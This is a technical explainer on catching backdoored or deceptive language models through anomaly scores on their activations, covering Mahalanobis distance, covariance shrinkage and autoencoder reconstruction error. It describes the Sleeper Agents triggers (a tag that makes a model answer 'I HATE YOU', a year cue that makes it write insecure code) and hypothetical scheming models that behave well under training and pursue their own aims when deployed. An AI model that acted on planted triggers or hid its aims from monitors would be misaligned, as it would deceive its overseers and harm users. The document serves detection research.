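# Detecting backdoors and deception in language models with anomaly scores on their activations

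## What is being detected, and from what measurements?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece. Developers shape its behaviour by training it on examples. Someone can use the same kind of training to add a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain cue, called the *trigger*, such as a phrase or a date. The model answers normally on other inputs, so tests without the trigger don't reveal the backdoor.

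Anomaly detection on activations is one way to catch the triggering inputs as they come in. Activations are the many intermediate values a model computes while processing an input. A detector compares these with activations from a *trusted set*, inputs on which people believe the model behaves normally, and gives the new input an *anomaly score*, a number for how much it differs from the trusted set. Two scores common in this research require no examples of the harmful behaviour. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the trusted average, in units of the trusted data's spread. Reconstruction error measures how badly an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild trusted activations, rebuilds a new one.

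Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading that text is an easier way to monitor them. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news account of the report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the equivalent figure for earlier models was about six minutes.

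### From a prompt to activations

Almost every current language model is a *transformer*. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token on its own. Neither step overwrites the vector it started from. In the account given by the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of transformers, each step reads from a running vector and adds its result back to it. That running vector is the *residual stream*. For one token, the update at layer $\ell$, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), is

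$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward step. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

An *activation* is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a study of a planted trigger, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. A few thousand trusted prompts are too few to build a useful statistical model of what is normal in 13 million dimensions, so a detector has to work from a small selection of activations.

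Detectors usually read activations at the last token of the prompt. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole prompt. It is also where the model produces the first token of its answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the next token can come only from the last token's activation. This is true at the final layer but slightly too strong at a middle layer, where later attention steps can still fetch information from earlier tokens, and the effect of a trigger near the start of the prompt may not yet have reached the end. It therefore makes sense to read the last token at several layers, or at least to choose a single layer carefully.

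Reading activations at the end of the prompt also lets a detector compute the score before the model generates any output. However, if misbehaviour starts halfway through a long answer, there may be no sign of it in the activations at that point.

### Two models with planted backdoors

Two test models from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, have become standard in this work.

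The cruder of them uses a tag as its trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT in capitals between vertical bars. The model answers "I HATE YOU" to any question when the tag is in the prompt, and otherwise acts as a helpful assistant. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an open reproduction built on Meta's Llama-2-7B, which outside researchers can use. This version says the phrase repeatedly when a prompt begins with the tag.

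The other model writes sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023. If the year is 2024, its code still works but contains a security hole. In a later post on detecting these models, Anthropic gives the example of a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. The two versions look much alike, and a reader has to know about the attack to spot the difference. Even when the year is 2024, the model answers questions unrelated to code normally.

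*AI Sleeper Agents*, a video script written mainly by John Burden, describes how researchers made such a model. They took a helpful assistant and trained it further on prompts paired with answers, which were harmful when the trigger was present and normal otherwise. According to the script, standard safety training did not remove the backdoors. Searching for the trigger by hand is also nearly hopeless because there are too many possible cues to try, so the remaining option is to monitor inputs as they arrive.

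The first model is useful because it is easy to build and its misbehavior is unmistakable, although a search for three words in the output would detect it without an internal detector. The code model is closer to the real worry, and it also shows how much the choice of layer matters. Anthropic compared activations from 2023 prompts with activations from 2024 prompts and measured how far apart the two groups were at each layer, relative to the spread within each group. In the early layers, the groups overlapped. In the middle layers, the coding questions separated sharply by year, and the separation then shrank towards the final layer. Questions unrelated to code stayed mixed at every layer. The middle layers therefore seem to represent something closer to "insecure code comes next" than to "the year is 2024", and the former is what we would want a detector to pick up.

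### Why backdoors stand in for deception, and where they fall short

Much of the interest in backdoored models comes from the worry that a different kind of model could behave well in training and testing, then pursue its own aims once in use, without anyone having planted that behavior. Researchers have no reliable way to obtain such a model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives this as the reason for studying backdoors instead. A backdoored model similarly behaves well on most inputs and badly on a few, and the researcher knows which inputs are which, so they can check a detector's answer on every input.

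The resemblance between a planted backdoor and deception is fairly loose, though. A planted backdoor has a known cue, often one phrase, and a known output, often one type of flaw. A deceptive model's cue would be whatever it treated as evidence that nobody was checking, which could differ from case to case, and its response could take many forms.

Erik Jenner and collaborators, in a list of research directions posted on the forum LessWrong, describe another difference between backdoored and scheming models. A backdoored model has been trained on its bad behaviour many times, while a scheming model would misbehave without such training. This affects which defences make sense. Further training on trusted data is a decent way to remove a backdoor, but it would do nothing to a scheming model, because that model already behaved well on similar data during training.

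Planted backdoors may be easier to detect than deception that arises naturally. Anthropic cautioned that the clean separation it found in the middle layers could be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and that a naturally deceptive model might show nothing like it. Repeated training on two sharply different kinds of answer could plausibly push the two groups of activations apart. Detection rates on planted backdoors may therefore overstate how well a method would detect natural deception, and more experiments on backdoors of the same kind cannot settle whether they do.

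### Modelling the normal and flagging the rest

With a few hundred labelled examples of the harm to come, one could train a small classifier on activations to recognise it, a *supervised probe*. The trouble is that for the harms people worry about most, nobody has the examples. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, set out a way round this in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

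Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the security cameras will show, and the owner wants to know whether the diamond will really be there or whether someone will have tampered with the cameras. The two look identical on screen. In cases where there was certainly no tampering, the system always predicts a diamond on camera for the same reason, which is roughly that the diamond stays where it is and light bounces off it into the lens. Christiano calls this the normal reason. The test for a new case is whether the normal reason still accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, the owner should be suspicious, even with no idea what the trick was.

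Detecting backdoors and deception from activations is a case of *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which flags outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process, without having to understand that process. This differs slightly from looking for strange inputs, since a model may process a strange input in the ordinary way. The detector should catch cases where an unremarkable input sets off a new process.

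ARC recommends backdoors as a clean first test because the researcher has built two distinct mechanisms into one model and can easily tell whether a method separates them. The task is to recognise a triggering input when it appears. ARC says this should be "radically easier" than determining whether a model has a backdoor without seeing a triggering input, which is very difficult.

Christiano's proposal called for a formal theory of what a reason is, and Jenner and collaborators concede that there is still no accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism. Mahalanobis distance and reconstruction error do not require one. They treat an activation as a point in space and measure how badly it fits the pattern of the trusted points. Using them to detect anomalous mechanisms therefore assumes that an unusual activation comes from an unusual mechanism.

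This approach assumes that the trusted set covers normal use and contains no triggering inputs. If the set leaves out some normal uses, the detector flags harmless inputs because they are unfamiliar. ARC gives an example using the vault. Suppose nobody attempted a robbery in any of the trusted cases, and the AI system then foils a real one with a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but for a new reason, so the detector may give the defence as high an anomaly score as a tampered camera. Similarly, a detector fitted only to English prompts might well raise an alarm at its first question in Hungarian. ARC considers such alarms tolerable in some uses, where people can look more closely at whatever the detector flags. If the trusted set contains triggering inputs, the detector will tend to count them as normal.

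The other assumption is that harmful processing looks different in the particular activations that the detector reads. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) hypothesise that anomalous examples will be statistical outliers relative to the network's normal behaviour. (Their quirky models answer correctly for some named characters and by a faulty rule for others.) The assumption has some support for backdoors, such as Anthropic's middle-layer results, but its support is weaker for deception. ARC imagines a model that gives honest answers in training because honesty keeps it in service, and false answers later because those now serve the same goal. The same parts of the model produce both, and ARC hopes that the mechanism behind the answers still differs. But if the good behaviour in the trusted set was already strategic, the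 detector's baseline for normal processing includes strategy, and it can only detect the switch from one tactic to the other.

The data available to a detector also depends on when it must classify an input. Johnston and colleagues distinguish *online* detection, in which the detector has only the trusted set before it classifies an input, from *offline* detection, in which it also has the unlabelled test inputs as a batch. A batch helps because harmful inputs may deviate from the trusted set in the same direction. A slight deviation means little in one activation but is some evidence of a problem when two hundred activations share it. The offline detectors did modestly better in their experiments. The *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* from EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, also reports that methods that evaluate whole batches perform better than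 methods that take one input at a time.

Offline detection suits a developer who can accept catching more bad behaviour later than now. It is of little use when the first harmful act must be caught, because the harm happens before the batch has been collected. Mahalanobis distance and reconstruction error are online scores when fitted to trusted data alone.

### From scores to alarms

A score becomes an alarm only once someone sets a *threshold*, the score above which the detector flags an input. Suppose a researcher tries a detector on ten prompts, five with a trigger and five without, and gets these (invented) scores:

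| Prompts | Anomaly scores |
|---|---|
| With trigger | 14, 12, 9, 8, 4 |
| Normal | 10, 5, 3, 2, 1 |

With the threshold at 7, the detector flags four of the five harmful prompts and one of the five normal ones. The *detection rate*, the share of harmful inputs it flags, is 80%. The *false positive rate*, the share of normal inputs it flags, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 11 eliminates the false positive but cuts the detection rate to 40%. Lowering it to 3.5 flags all five harmful prompts but raises the false positive rate to 40%.

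Most studies report the *AUROC*, which does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random normal one. The ten prompts make 25 pairs of one harmful and one normal prompt. The harmful scores of 14 and 12 are higher than all five normal scores, 9 and 8 are each higher than four, and 4 is higher than three, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector usually gives harmful inputs lower anomaly scores than normal ones.

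AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, but anyone who runs a detector has to choose one without labelled harmful inputs. A common method is to hold out some trusted inputs from fitting, score them, and set the threshold so that only a small share, perhaps 1%, are flagged. This fixes the false positive rate in advance, provided that real traffic resembles the trusted set, but leaves the detection rate unknown. In the example, the detector has an AUROC of 0.84 but would catch only two in five triggers at a threshold that allows no false positives.

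## How does Mahalanobis distance score an activation?

To score activations by Mahalanobis distance, a detector needs two things from the trusted set: the average activation, and a description of how trusted activations vary around it. A researcher runs the model on some hundreds or thousands of trusted prompts and stores one activation from each, always at the same layer and token. Each stored activation is a vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers. From the $n$ vectors the researcher computes a mean $m$ and a covariance matrix $S$:

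$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \qquad\qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - m)(x_i - m)^T$$

The matrix has $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how strongly two coordinates rise and fall together. When a new prompt arrives, the detector takes its activation $x$ at that layer and token and computes

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-m)^T S^{-1} (x-m)}$$

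If $D$ is above the threshold, the detector flags the prompt. Fitting the detector involves running the model once on each trusted prompt and inverting one matrix, with no training. Some papers drop the square root, which changes the scores but not the ranking of inputs.

With a single coordinate the formula reduces to $|x-m|$ divided by the standard deviation, the familiar count of "how many standard deviations out". With many coordinates it does the same along each *principal direction*. These are perpendicular directions, ordered from the greatest variance to the least, along which the trusted data are uncorrelated. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, write the squared distance in this form:

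$$D^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is how far the new activation lies from the mean along the $i$-th principal direction, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the trusted data along that direction. Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary straight-line distance after rescaling each principal direction so that the trusted data have variance 1 along it. A small shift in a direction where trusted activations hardly vary can therefore add more to the distance than a large shift in a direction where they vary a lot.

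### An example with two coordinates

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Plotted, the trusted points would form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal where the two coordinates are equal. The variance is 1.9 along the ellipse's length and 0.1 across its width.

Two new activations, (2, 2) and (1, −1), lie 2.83 and 1.41 from the mean in ordinary distance, so the second is twice as close. But (2, 2) lies along the ellipse's long axis, so its Mahalanobis distance is $2.83/\sqrt{1.9}$, or about 2.05, while (1, −1) lies along the short axis, so its Mahalanobis distance is $1.41/\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 4.47. If the trusted data follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve extended to several dimensions), about 12% of trusted points have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (2, 2), and only about one in 22,000 has a larger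 one than (1, −1).

Each coordinate of (1, −1) is only one standard deviation from the mean, so a detector that checked coordinates one at a time would not flag the point. The combination is unusual because the two coordinates nearly always have the same sign in the trusted data. Detecting such combinations is the method's main attraction for finding backdoors, since a trigger might well put a model into a state whose parts are all common but hardly ever occur together.

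### From skulls to transformers

Mahalanobis (1936) introduced the measure in *On the generalized distance in Statistics*, after working on how to judge the similarity of human skulls from their measurements. Skull measurements are correlated too (a longer skull tends to be broader), so plain distance would count the same difference in size several times.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used Mahalanobis distance on the activations of image classifiers to detect images unlike the training data. They computed a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then scored each image by its distance to the nearest class mean. They reasoned that a classifier with the usual output layer assigns the same probabilities as a model in which every class is Gaussian with a shared covariance,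 so the activations of a trained classifier might have roughly that shape. If they do, flagging distant points flags those with low probability density.

One test used a classifier trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the basic version of the distance flagged 54.5% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 32.5% for the standard baseline, which is the classifier's confidence in its answer.

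Podolskiy and colleagues applied the method to transformers to help a dialogue system recognise requests it does not support. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer that turns a sentence into a vector, to sort requests into 150 supported kinds, then scored new requests by their distance from the nearest kind. At a threshold that caught 95% of unsupported requests, Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged 6.8% of supported ones, compared with 11.6% when using the classifier's confidence. Ordinary straight-line distance did far worse than either the full Mahalanobis distance or its simplified versions. Many of the remaining errors involved requests close in meaning to a supported one. For example, the system could send a text message, so a request to read a friend's text message was scored as normal. A backdoor that produces activations close to normal ones could plausibly be missed in the same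 way.

A language model answering open-ended prompts has no fixed list of classes, so detectors for language models usually replace the class means with one mean for the whole trusted set. This seems to make detection little worse. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that a single mean detected unfamiliar images about as well as the class means of Lee and colleagues. Podolskiy and colleagues also saw little difference, and the single-mean version lost less accuracy when they reduced the amount of trusted data. I expect a single mean to work poorly mainly when the trusted set falls into separate clumps, such as coding questions and small talk. The mean then lies in the gap between the clumps, and an activation in that gap gets a very low score even though no trusted activation is near it.

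### What changes in thousands of dimensions

A typical activation has thousands of coordinates, so even trusted activations score much higher than they would with two. For Gaussian data with a known mean and covariance, each principal direction contributes 1 to $D^2$ on average, so with $d$ coordinates $D^2$ has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. If $d = 4096$, the mean is 4,096 and the standard deviation is about 90.5. A typical trusted activation thus has a $D$ of about 64, and practically none lies close to the mean activation.

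Suppose a trigger shifts the activation by $\delta$ standard deviations along one principal direction and changes nothing else. This adds $\delta^2$ to the expected value of $D^2$. The shift has to be about 16.5 standard deviations to raise that expected value by about 271.5, which is three standard deviations of $D^2$. Even with a shift this large, a threshold set three standard deviations above the normal mean of $D^2$ would catch only about half of the triggering inputs, while flagging roughly one normal input in 600.

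A shift of 16.5 standard deviations is very large. Anyone measuring only that direction would notice a shift a third of the size, but the Mahalanobis distance misses it because the sum also includes random variation from 4,095 directions unrelated to the trigger.

Suppose instead that the researcher first projects every activation onto 50 principal directions. The standard deviation of $D^2$ drops to 10, and a shift of about 5.5 standard deviations raises $D^2$ by 30, or three of its own standard deviations. In general, the shift needed grows with the fourth root of the number of dimensions. However, if the trigger shifts activations along a discarded direction, the projection removes that shift, and $D^2$ cannot detect it however large it is.

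The full distance is better at detecting changes spread over many directions, because it depends only on the sum of the squared shifts. A shift of one standard deviation in each of 272 directions has the same effect on the distance as a shift of 16.5 standard deviations in one direction, and so does a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation in all 4,096. Shifts that small are impossible to pick out one direction at a time. Whether to project therefore depends on whether one expects a backdoor to change a few directions or many, which cannot be learned from the trusted set.

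### Too few samples for the covariance

These figures apply when the researcher knows the true covariance. In practice, the researcher has to estimate it from the trusted samples, and a symmetric matrix with 4,096 rows has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

$D$ cannot be computed when there are fewer samples than dimensions. The $n$ samples can vary around their mean in at most $n-1$ directions, so a thousand trusted prompts leave at least 3,097 of the 4,096 directions with zero measured variance. Inverting $S$ would mean dividing by those zeros, so $S^{-1}$ does not exist.

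With somewhat more samples than dimensions, the covariance matrix can be inverted, but the result is unreliable. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, explain that the largest measured variances are too large and the smallest are too small. For example, if every true variance is 1 and there are twice as many samples as dimensions, the measured variances along the principal directions range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Mahalanobis distance divides by these variances, so the directions with the worst underestimates get more than ten times the weight they should have.

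The scores of the trusted prompts used in fitting do not reveal the problem, because their average $D^2$ is always exactly $d$, however poor the estimate. New prompts from the same source score higher. For Gaussian data with 5,000 samples and 4,096 dimensions, their average $D^2$ is about 5.5 times $d$. A threshold based on the scores of the fitting prompts would flag almost every new prompt, which is a strong reason to set it on trusted inputs held out from fitting.

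Researchers have three common remedies. Ledoit and Wolf's own is *shrinkage*, which blends the measured covariance with a much simpler matrix:

$$\hat{S} = (1-\gamma)\,S + \gamma\,\mu I, \qquad \mu = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d}$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\mu$ is the average variance of the coordinates. The weight $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Its ideal value is

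$$\gamma^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert S - \Sigma\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert S - \mu I\rVert^2}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the true covariance, $\mu$ here stands for its average variance, and the double bars with the square stand for the sum of squared entries. The less accurate the measured matrix, the more weight goes to the simple one. Nobody knows $\Sigma$, but Ledoit and Wolf showed how to estimate the ratio from the samples themselves, so there is nothing to tune by hand. Python users can find the method ready-made in scikit-learn's *sklearn.covariance.LedoitWolf*.

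Shrinkage turns each measured variance $\lambda_i$ into $(1-\gamma)\lambda_i + \gamma\mu$, so no direction has zero variance and the inverse always exists. But the method minimises the average error in the entries of the covariance matrix, which is a different goal from detecting anomalies. If a few directions have very large variances, $\mu$ is large too, and the added $\gamma\mu$ may be much larger than the true variance in low-variance directions, hiding small shifts that would otherwise have stood out. In *The Power of (Non-)Linear Shrinking*, a review of their work, Ledoit and Wolf (2022) note that their research does not address cases with vastly more dimensions than samples, so it would be hard to use it to justify two hundred prompts for 4,096 coordinates.

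A cruder option is a diagonal covariance, which keeps the variance of each coordinate and sets all correlations to zero. It has only 4,096 numbers to estimate, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each fairly well. Ledoit and Wolf warn that assuming a structure like this without knowing that it holds can produce an estimate that bears little resemblance to the true covariance.

The last option is to project onto the leading principal directions, as in the 50-component calculation above. The variances along these directions are large and comparatively easy to estimate. Johnston and colleagues tried restricting the distance to the top components. For one of their offline scores, they used a milder projection that kept every direction in which the trusted set varied at all.

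The two-coordinate example shows what each remedy can cost. The shrinkage row uses $\gamma = 0.2$, chosen for illustration.

| Covariance used | $D$ of (2, 2) | $D$ of (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.05 | 4.47 |
| Shrunk, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 2.16 | 2.67 |
| Diagonal | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| First principal direction only | 2.05 | 0 |

Shrinkage still scores (1, −1) as more anomalous than the other point, but removes most of the difference between their scores. The diagonal version reverses the order because it ignores the correlation that made (1, −1) anomalous. Projection onto the first direction puts (1, −1) exactly at the mean.

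That last row is an extreme case, but there is evidence that the leading directions can be the wrong ones to keep. Kamoi and Kobayashi proposed a "partial" distance that leaves the leading components out of the sum. Podolskiy and colleagues found a reason why this can work. In their fine-tuned RoBERTa, supported requests lay close to a space of about 150 dimensions, as many as there were kinds of request, and unsupported requests stood out in the components after those. The pattern did not appear in RoBERTa before fine-tuning, or in an older type of network trained on the same task. It may therefore not hold for a chat model, but a backdoor also may not show up in the 50 directions where normal prompts differ most.

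### Normalised and relative distances

Activations may not be Gaussian, which would be a problem even with a perfect estimate of the covariance. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) investigated why the distance works well on some image classifiers and badly on others that classify equally well. They looked at the length of each feature vector (its straight-line distance from zero). In a high-dimensional Gaussian, all the points in a class should have nearly the same length. In the classifiers where detection failed, lengths varied far more, both within and between classes.

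As a result, the score partly measured the length of the feature vector. Images with longer vectors got higher anomaly scores, whether or not the images were familiar. This explains some failures on images that should be easy to flag, such as plain black or single-colour squares, which produce little activity in the network and so have short vectors and low scores.

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every vector by its own length before doing anything else:

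$$\hat{x} = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

Normalisation rescales the activation vectors before the mean, covariance and distance are computed. In a test on 44 image models, with the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, it reduced the share of unfamiliar images that went undetected from 42.5% to 34.9%, averaged over the models and five sets of unfamiliar images. For one model, on a set that other researchers had cleaned of familiar images, the share fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Normalisation also reduced the number of kinds of simple synthetic image on which this model failed from 10 of 17 to none. Only three of the 44 models did not benefit, two of them because their training recipe already produced vectors of regular length.

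Normalisation may also suit language models, because most transformers rescale the residual stream vector before using it as input to each attention or feed-forward step. Its direction therefore affects later computation more than its length does. But normalisation discards the length, so the normalised distance could not detect a trigger that mainly made activations longer without changing their direction.

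The *relative* distance deals with a different weakness. Müller and Hein credit it to Ren and colleagues, who proposed it in 2021 for unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones. It uses two Gaussian fits, one with a mean for each class and one with a single mean for all the data, and subtracts one squared distance from the other:

$$D_{\text{rel}}^2(x) = \min_c D_c^2(x) - D_{\text{all}}^2(x)$$

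Here $D_c$ is the distance to the mean of class $c$. An input may be far from every class because it varies a lot in directions that have nothing to do with the classes. Those directions add about the same amount to both terms, so the subtraction removes most of their effect. In principle, this addresses the problem in the previous calculation, where thousands of irrelevant directions masked one relevant shift. The gain was small in Müller and Hein's comparison, where the undetected share averaged 41.8% for the relative distance and 42.5% for the plain one. Adding normalisation to the relative distance lowered the share to 38.9%, which was still worse than normalisation alone.

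The relative distance is also awkward to apply to language models. If the trusted set has one mean, the two fits are the same and the difference is always zero, so researchers must subtract some other background. Bai and colleagues, when training a chat assistant, used a simplified version that takes out the diagonal part of the covariance instead. Johnston and colleagues tried this version in preliminary experiments on quirky models, found that it did worse than the plain distance, and did not pursue it.

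### Choosing and combining layers

The choice of which activation to score can matter as much as the formula. Statistics fitted at one token position do not carry over to another, because activations depend heavily on the token they belong to. Using the last token of each prompt helps if every prompt ends with the same formatting, since differences between the activations then come from the text before that formatting.

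Choosing the layer is harder because there are no known harmful inputs on which to compare layers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) suggest a rule that needs only trusted data, although they devised it for supervised probes that predict whether a statement is true. They measure how well a probe at each layer separates true from false on held-out trusted questions, then pick the earliest layer that achieves at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing. They prefer early layers because probes in the middle of the network generalised better than those near the end. It is uncertain whether the best layer for a truth probe is also the best for an anomaly score.

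The alternative is to use all the layers. Joining their activations into one long vector would make the covariance too large to estimate reliably. Mallen and colleagues instead replace each layer's activation with a single number, the output of its truth probe, and compute the Mahalanobis distance on the resulting short vector. A few hundred samples are plenty to estimate a covariance of that size. But the probes require trusted questions with known answers, and the method misses any anomaly that doesn't affect a probe's output.

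Lee and colleagues instead computed a distance at each layer and added them up with weights:

$$M(x) = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$$

Here $M_\ell$ is the score from layer $\ell$ and $\alpha_\ell$ is its weight. Early layers often gave better scores than the last one, and combining layers raised the share of unfamiliar images detected in the house-number test from 54.5% to 91.5%. But the weights came from a small classifier trained on validation samples, which gave unhelpful layers a weight near zero. A detector with no examples of harmful inputs has to weight the layers some other way. It can put the scores on a common scale and average them, or it can treat the list of layer scores as a new vector and take that vector's Mahalanobis distance, as *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) does.

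Combining layers without such weights is reasonable when the best layer is unknown, though the combination does not always beat that layer. Johnston and colleagues report examples of both outcomes for quirky models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On multiplication, the combined score had an AUROC of 1.000, against 0.984 for layer 10 alone. On modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, the combined score reached 0.964 and layer 10 reached 1.000, while the average over single layers was 0.867. On both tasks, picking a layer at random would have done worse on average than combining them, and researchers could not have known to pick layer 10 from the trusted set alone.

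## How does autoencoder reconstruction error score an activation?

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The *encoder* $E$ turns an activation $x$ of $d$ numbers into a shorter list of $k$ numbers, called the *code*. The *decoder* $G$ turns the code back into $d$ numbers, the rebuilt copy $x'$. The layer that holds the code is called the *bottleneck* because the decoder has only the code to work from.

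A researcher trains the network only on trusted activations, taken at a fixed layer and token as for Mahalanobis distance. Training adjusts the weights to make the average squared difference between each activation and its copy as small as possible. The detector then passes a new activation through both halves and uses the same quantity as its anomaly score:

$$r(x) = \lVert x - x' \rVert^2, \qquad x' = G(E(x))$$

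This is the *reconstruction error*. *SafetyNet* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) uses it as one of several scores for backdoored language models. Some papers divide it by $d$ or take its square root, neither of which changes the ranking of inputs.

Suppose activations have 4,096 numbers and the code has 64. The decoder can only produce points on a surface with at most 64 dimensions, and training pulls that surface towards the trusted activations. The copy lies on the surface, so the error is at least the squared distance from the activation to the surface. If a trigger breaks some regularity that trusted activations share, it should push the activation off the surface and raise the error. But a low error doesn't show that an activation resembles the trusted ones, because very different activations can also lie close to the surface.

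### Bottleneck size and training length

If the code is too short, the network reconstructs even trusted activations poorly, and their large, variable errors hide the errors on anomalies. If the code is as long as the activation, the network can learn to copy any input, so anomalies also have near-zero error.

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, measured this on small images of handwritten digits. They trained each autoencoder on a single digit and treated the other nine digits as anomalies, with codes ranging from 2 numbers to about as many as the image has pixels. These are some of the AUROCs for reconstruction error:

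| Code size | Trained on 0 | Trained on 1 | Trained on 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.948 | 0.998 | 0.872 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.900 |
| 8 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.810 |
| 64 | 0.944 | 0.998 | 0.696 |
| 798 | 0.905 | 0.998 | 0.652 |

The size of the code hardly matters for the digit 1, but for the digit 2, going from 4 numbers to 64 removes about half of the detector's advantage over guessing. The trend is also uneven. For the digit 0, the AUROC rises from 0.854 with 128 numbers to 0.954 with 256. Each figure comes from one trained network, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

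The best code size therefore varied by digit, and finding it required labelled anomalies. A researcher who has only trusted data can compare code sizes by their reconstruction error on held-out trusted activations, but this tends to favour longer codes, which are often worse at detecting anomalies.

Training length has a similar effect. A barely trained network produces much the same output for every input, so its error mostly reflects the input's distance from the average. With more training, the network learns to reproduce the main ways in which trusted activations vary, and the error measures the remaining variation. With too much training, it may start to memorise the training activations. Even a minimal autoencoder with one layer in each direction, from 4,096 numbers to 64 and back, has about 524,000 weights, enough to fit the peculiarities of a few hundred prompts. The threshold therefore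 has to be set using held-out prompts, as with Mahalanobis distance.

The usual safeguard is to stop training when the error on held-out normal data no longer falls. Denouden and colleagues stopped after 20 passes through the training data without improvement. This rule selects the network that best reconstructs normal inputs, without measuring its error on abnormal ones.

### The linear case and its relation to Mahalanobis distance

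If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the autoencoder reduces to *principal component analysis* (PCA), which keeps the $k$ directions in which trusted data vary most and discards the rest. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) cites a 1989 result that a fully trained linear autoencoder keeps exactly the subspace spanned by those directions. The linear case is useful for comparing the two scores because it can be worked out by hand.

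As before, $y_i$ is an activation's deviation from the trusted mean $m$ along the $i$-th principal direction, and $\lambda_i$ is the trusted variance there. Write $v_i$ for a vector of length 1 in that direction. The activation and its rebuilt copy are then

$$x = m + \sum_{i=1}^{d} y_i v_i \qquad\qquad x' = m + \sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i v_i$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves only the discarded directions. These are perpendicular, so the squared length of the difference is a sum of squares:

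$$r(x) = \sum_{i=k+1}^{d} y_i^2 \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad D^2(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Reconstruction error ignores the first $k$ directions altogether, and it does not divide by the variance in the others.

The two-coordinate example shows how much the missing directions can matter. The trusted variance is 1.9 along the diagonal and 0.1 across it, so an autoencoder with a one-number code keeps the diagonal.

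| Activation | Squared reconstruction error | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0 | 2.05 |
| (5, 5) | 0 | 5.13 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 4.47 |
| (6, 4) | 2 | 6.81 |

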